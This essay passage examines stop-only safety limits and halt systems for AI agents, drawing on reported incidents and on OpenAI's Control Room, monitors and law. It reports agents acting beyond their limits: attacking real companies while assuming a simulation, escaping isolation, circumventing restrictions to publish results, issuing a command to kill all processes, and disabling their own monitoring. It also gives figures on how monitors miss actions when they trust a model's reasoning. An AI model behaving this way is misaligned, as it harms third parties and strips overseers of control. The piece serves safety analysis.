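A limit that let the agent act freely in a simulation but required approval in the real world would therefore have failed if it relied on the agent's own judgement. It would have failed in another of the incidents even though Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The model assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded and altered user data. Stronger signs that the company was real made no difference in reruns. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

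It is better to test whether the agent had permission to reach a system than whether the system was real. The limit could let the agent work freely on a list of named machines and require a person's approval for anything else. Equipment outside the agent would check the destination of each connection. In two incidents, the agent reached the internet through machines inside the exercise, so the equipment would also have to check traffic from those machines.

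This would probably have stopped all four incidents, but only if the equipment worked and somebody had listed the systems the agent could attack, which none of the instructions did. Isolation from the internet was already supposed to enforce a similar limit, but it failed because of one configuration error. Boeing's original MCAS had the same weakness because it relied on a single sensor. A second, independent check, such as an alarm when any traffic left the exercise, would have made a single error much less dangerous.

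Reminding the agent of the rules did not reliably stop it. When investigators added a message restricting the task to the named systems, Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

Anthropic also tested whether the auto mode classifier would have intervened in three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and 7% of those by an unreleased research model. The research model's attack looked much like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Auto mode asks a person after 20 blocks, which at a 7% block rate would take nearly 300 actions on average.

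Another monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier, and it suggests that a one-directional limit should also be based on an agent's actions rather than its stated reasons.

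Newer models do better but still need the limit. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the figures may overstate the danger in real use.

### When an agent cannot give up

A one-directional limit should always leave the agent free to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outside system.

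The research model had a similar problem when the test environment shut its target down after 24 hours. It searched the internet for the target and attacked unrelated systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Investigators then changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty. With that change, it stopped within four steps in every rerun from the moment it discovered that the target was gone.

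## Automated systems that may halt or isolate but not restart

Stop-only insulin pumps resume delivery by themselves, because going without insulin soon becomes dangerous. Some security and AI monitoring systems are stricter. Their software may halt or isolate something on its own, but a person has to restore it. This works best when a long stop causes little harm beyond delay.

### Isolating a computer during an attack

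Security software on a company's network looks for signs of an attack, such as a program that suddenly encrypts hundreds of files. Some products can then cut the affected computer off from the network or disable the user's account without waiting for approval. An analyst investigates and decides when to reconnect the computer.

The software isolates a computer without waiting for a person because an attack can spread within minutes, often when nobody is at work. A person decides when to reconnect it because the computer may still be compromised even if it shows no suspicious activity. When a patient's glucose rises, the danger has usually passed, but an attacker can stop doing anything suspicious and wait. If the computer reconnected itself after an hour without suspicious activity, that attacker would regain access.

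Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and one real attack a month, and its software wrongly isolates one computer a day. That is about 30 needless isolations for every real attack. If an employee loses an hour of work each time, most companies would accept that. The greater risk may be that analysts get used to false alarms and reconnect the one infected computer without looking closely, much as users of coding agents approve dangerous commands by habit.

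### How OpenAI's halt system works

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out the safeguards the company now uses from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training because it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm.

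OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that halts research jobs. It stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If they find a possible problem, they alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
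3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for model output, the servers check its permission and refuse the request.

Software can therefore give the order without a person, and staff who receive an alert presumably can too. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. 日本時事新聞 also reports that the block works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

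Thirty-five seconds can still be a long time for a large job. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each agent took an action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in total before the halt was complete.

If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. Basal-IQ, by contrast, resumes insulin when it loses the sensor signal. OpenAI can use the stricter default because stopping a training run for a day wastes time and money, whereas a patient without insulin for a day could die. But one fault in Control Room could halt every frontier research job at the company.

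### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) gives the sequence of events in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

| Time after the first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
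| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, said that the company's most urgent alerts went to the safety, security and research teams. These teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended after about 42 minutes.

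The rule favours stopping because the teams need a reason to let a job continue but not to pause it. However, it still relies on a person to carry it out. An automatic stop is meant to remove that reliance, but here both the automatic stop and the human backup failed to end the run quickly.

A faster halt would have shortened only the last step. The 35-second limit starts when Control Room receives the order, but in September the agent had been on the internet for 12 minutes, about 20 times that limit, before there was an alert. For an agent that can do serious damage in a few minutes, OpenAI would gain more from faster detection or better isolation than from reducing the 35 seconds to zero.

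### Who restarts the work

The news reports on Control Room explain how a job stops but give no general rule for restarting one. OpenAI's earlier pauses suggest that people decide whether a job restarts. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, and examined each workload separately. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes first. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also said it would never resume training the model involved.

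OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Under such a rule, a run could be stopped on suspicion but restarted only with evidence. This is a good rule when the cause of the problem is unknown, because a model that has found one gap in its isolation may well find another.

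A failure of Control Room itself seems to be an exception, because requests work again once the service returns, apparently without a review of each job. This is reasonable after an ordinary fault, which is not evidence about how the models behaved. If tampering caused the failure, somebody should find out who or what was responsible before the jobs continue.

OpenAI has two other systems in which software can stop an agent, and they handle the restart differently.

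| System | What the software can stop | Who restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room | A research job | OpenAI staff, judging by earlier pauses |
| Monitor for long-running agents inside OpenAI | A session | The user, after examining it |
| Monitor for agents that outside developers build | A conversation | No general way to resume it |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents. The company built it after a model designed to work for long periods kept looking for ways around its restrictions. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, not just single steps. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

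If the user decides whether to restart, a false alarm causes little delay, because the user knows the task and can restart it at once. But the user wants the task finished, which is a reason to accept an innocent explanation for whatever triggered the halt. A colleague with no stake in the result might judge more carefully but take longer.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. It gives no figures for false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much less cautious the adjusted version is.

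The monitor for outside developers is stricter about restarting. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry a stopped task automatically, and to have the user or operator compare the agent's actions with the intended work. An automatic retry would turn the stop into a short delay. A user could presumably still assign the same task in a new conversation, so the stop applies only to the conversation.

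This monitor's ability to stop an agent depends on how the developer's software connects to OpenAI. With some types of connection, the monitor can detect that a new request continues a stopped conversation and block it. With others it can only send an alert, and one older type is not covered. Two agents doing the same work with the same model may therefore have different protection because of a technical choice unrelated to safety.

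### What a halt leaves behind

A halt prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. OpenAI's monitor for outside developers checks actions while the agent keeps working, so a harmful action may finish before the stop arrives. OpenAI warns that an alert marked "paused" shows only that the system has recorded a block. The developer still has to check whether the agent has stopped.

One of the long-running model's mistakes shows how little stopping a system late can achieve. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model, as part of a public contest. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it got around its restrictions and also published it on the contest's website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record entries that cite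 it. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had published customer records, they would have been just as impossible to take back.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems that wouldn't have occurred if it had finished or never started. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts to a new database, deleting each one from the old database after copying it, and a monitor halts it after 60,000. Neither database is complete, and the company may be unable to take orders until an engineer works out which database holds each account. Blocking the agent's output prevents it from cleaning up and doesn't by itself cancel a command that is already running.

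A different order of steps avoids most of this. The agent could copy all the accounts, check the copies, and delete nothing until the company had switched to the new database. A halt at any point before the switch would leave the old database complete and in use. The company would have to require this order in advance, because a monitor that detects an attack on the database has to halt the agent immediately, even in the middle of a step.

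Automatic rollback is another way to stop without interrupting service. A company can give a new version of its software to a small share of customers and have a program restore the old version if errors increase. For example, if 0.5% of orders failed with the old version and 3% with the new one, the program would return everyone to the old version, and an engineer would decide when to try again. The 530G insulin pump similarly returns to a basal rate that a person has already chosen.

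Rollback is safe only while the old version still works. If the new version has changed how the database stores orders, the old one may be unable to read them, and rolling back could turn a 3% failure rate into a complete outage. For such releases, a person should approve the rollback as well as the next attempt.

### When stopping is the harmful action

Taking some computers offline can be dangerous. If security software isolates a hospital server that holds medication records, for example, nurses may be unable to see patients' doses and allergies, although an attacker who encrypted the records would do the same damage for longer.

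The rule from the comparison of drugs also applies here. If a missed attack on an office laptop is 49 times as harmful as a needless isolation, the software should isolate the laptop whenever the probability of an attack is above 2%. If the two harms are equal for the hospital server, the probability must be above 50%. The hospital could exempt the server from automatic isolation and have the software call an analyst instead. It could also let the software block the server's internet connection but keep its connection to the wards, which would stop some attacks while nurses could still read the records.

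Agents can also misuse the power to stop things. When all its commands were hanging, the long-running model at OpenAI once issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out without taking effect, and OpenAI classed the incident as low severity. A one-directional limit that treated every stop as safe would have allowed the command, even if other people's work had been running there. It would be better to let an agent freely stop only the processes it started.

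Pausing research can delay safety work, a less visible harm. In August 2026, many workloads involving OpenAI's upcoming Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of the research meant to make the models safer. The company also reported great expense and delay. The pause was probably justified after a break-in at another company, but its effects give staff a reason to resume early, which is an argument for having someone other than the delayed researchers approve the restart.

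### Stopping rules in law

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems but leaves the stopping to people. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems, which include those that employers use to select job applicants, must design them so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also calls for the people in charge to remain aware of automation bias.

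The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the maker has to work out what it is for each system. A system that sorts job applications can stop, but one that controls a drug infusion may have to continue at a fixed rate, as a norepinephrine pump would. Article 14 doesn't require a system to stop itself, and it has no rule about who may restart one. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it wouldn't normally cover a halt system for training runs.

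The original start date for Article 14 was 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

American proposals focus on who can order a system to stop. Stan describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill would leave control of the switch with the companies, and one senator blocked it in September 2026. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. The failed stop at OpenAI two days later is a good argument for regular checks.

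A legal order may also be hard to carry out. Large models run in many data centres, and the company may not control all of them. Engineers build these centres so that no single failure can stop the service. OpenAI's research jobs are easier to halt because they all depend on permission from one system.

### Keeping the power to stop

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Switching off a monitor removes the means of noticing the next mistake, even though it may look like a harmless stop and may make a system faster or more stable. A one-directional limit must therefore define "safer" to include leaving oversight intact, and any action that reduces monitoring, logging or the ability to halt should need a person's approval.

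Control Room's fallback mode enforces part of this. An agent that disabled the halt system would lose its own access to the model and so gain nothing. This protection doesn't automatically extend to the monitors that send the stop orders. If an agent blinded a monitor while Control Room kept working, no order would arrive and the job would continue. OpenAI could address this by having each monitor send a regular signal that it is working, and by halting the job when the signal stops.
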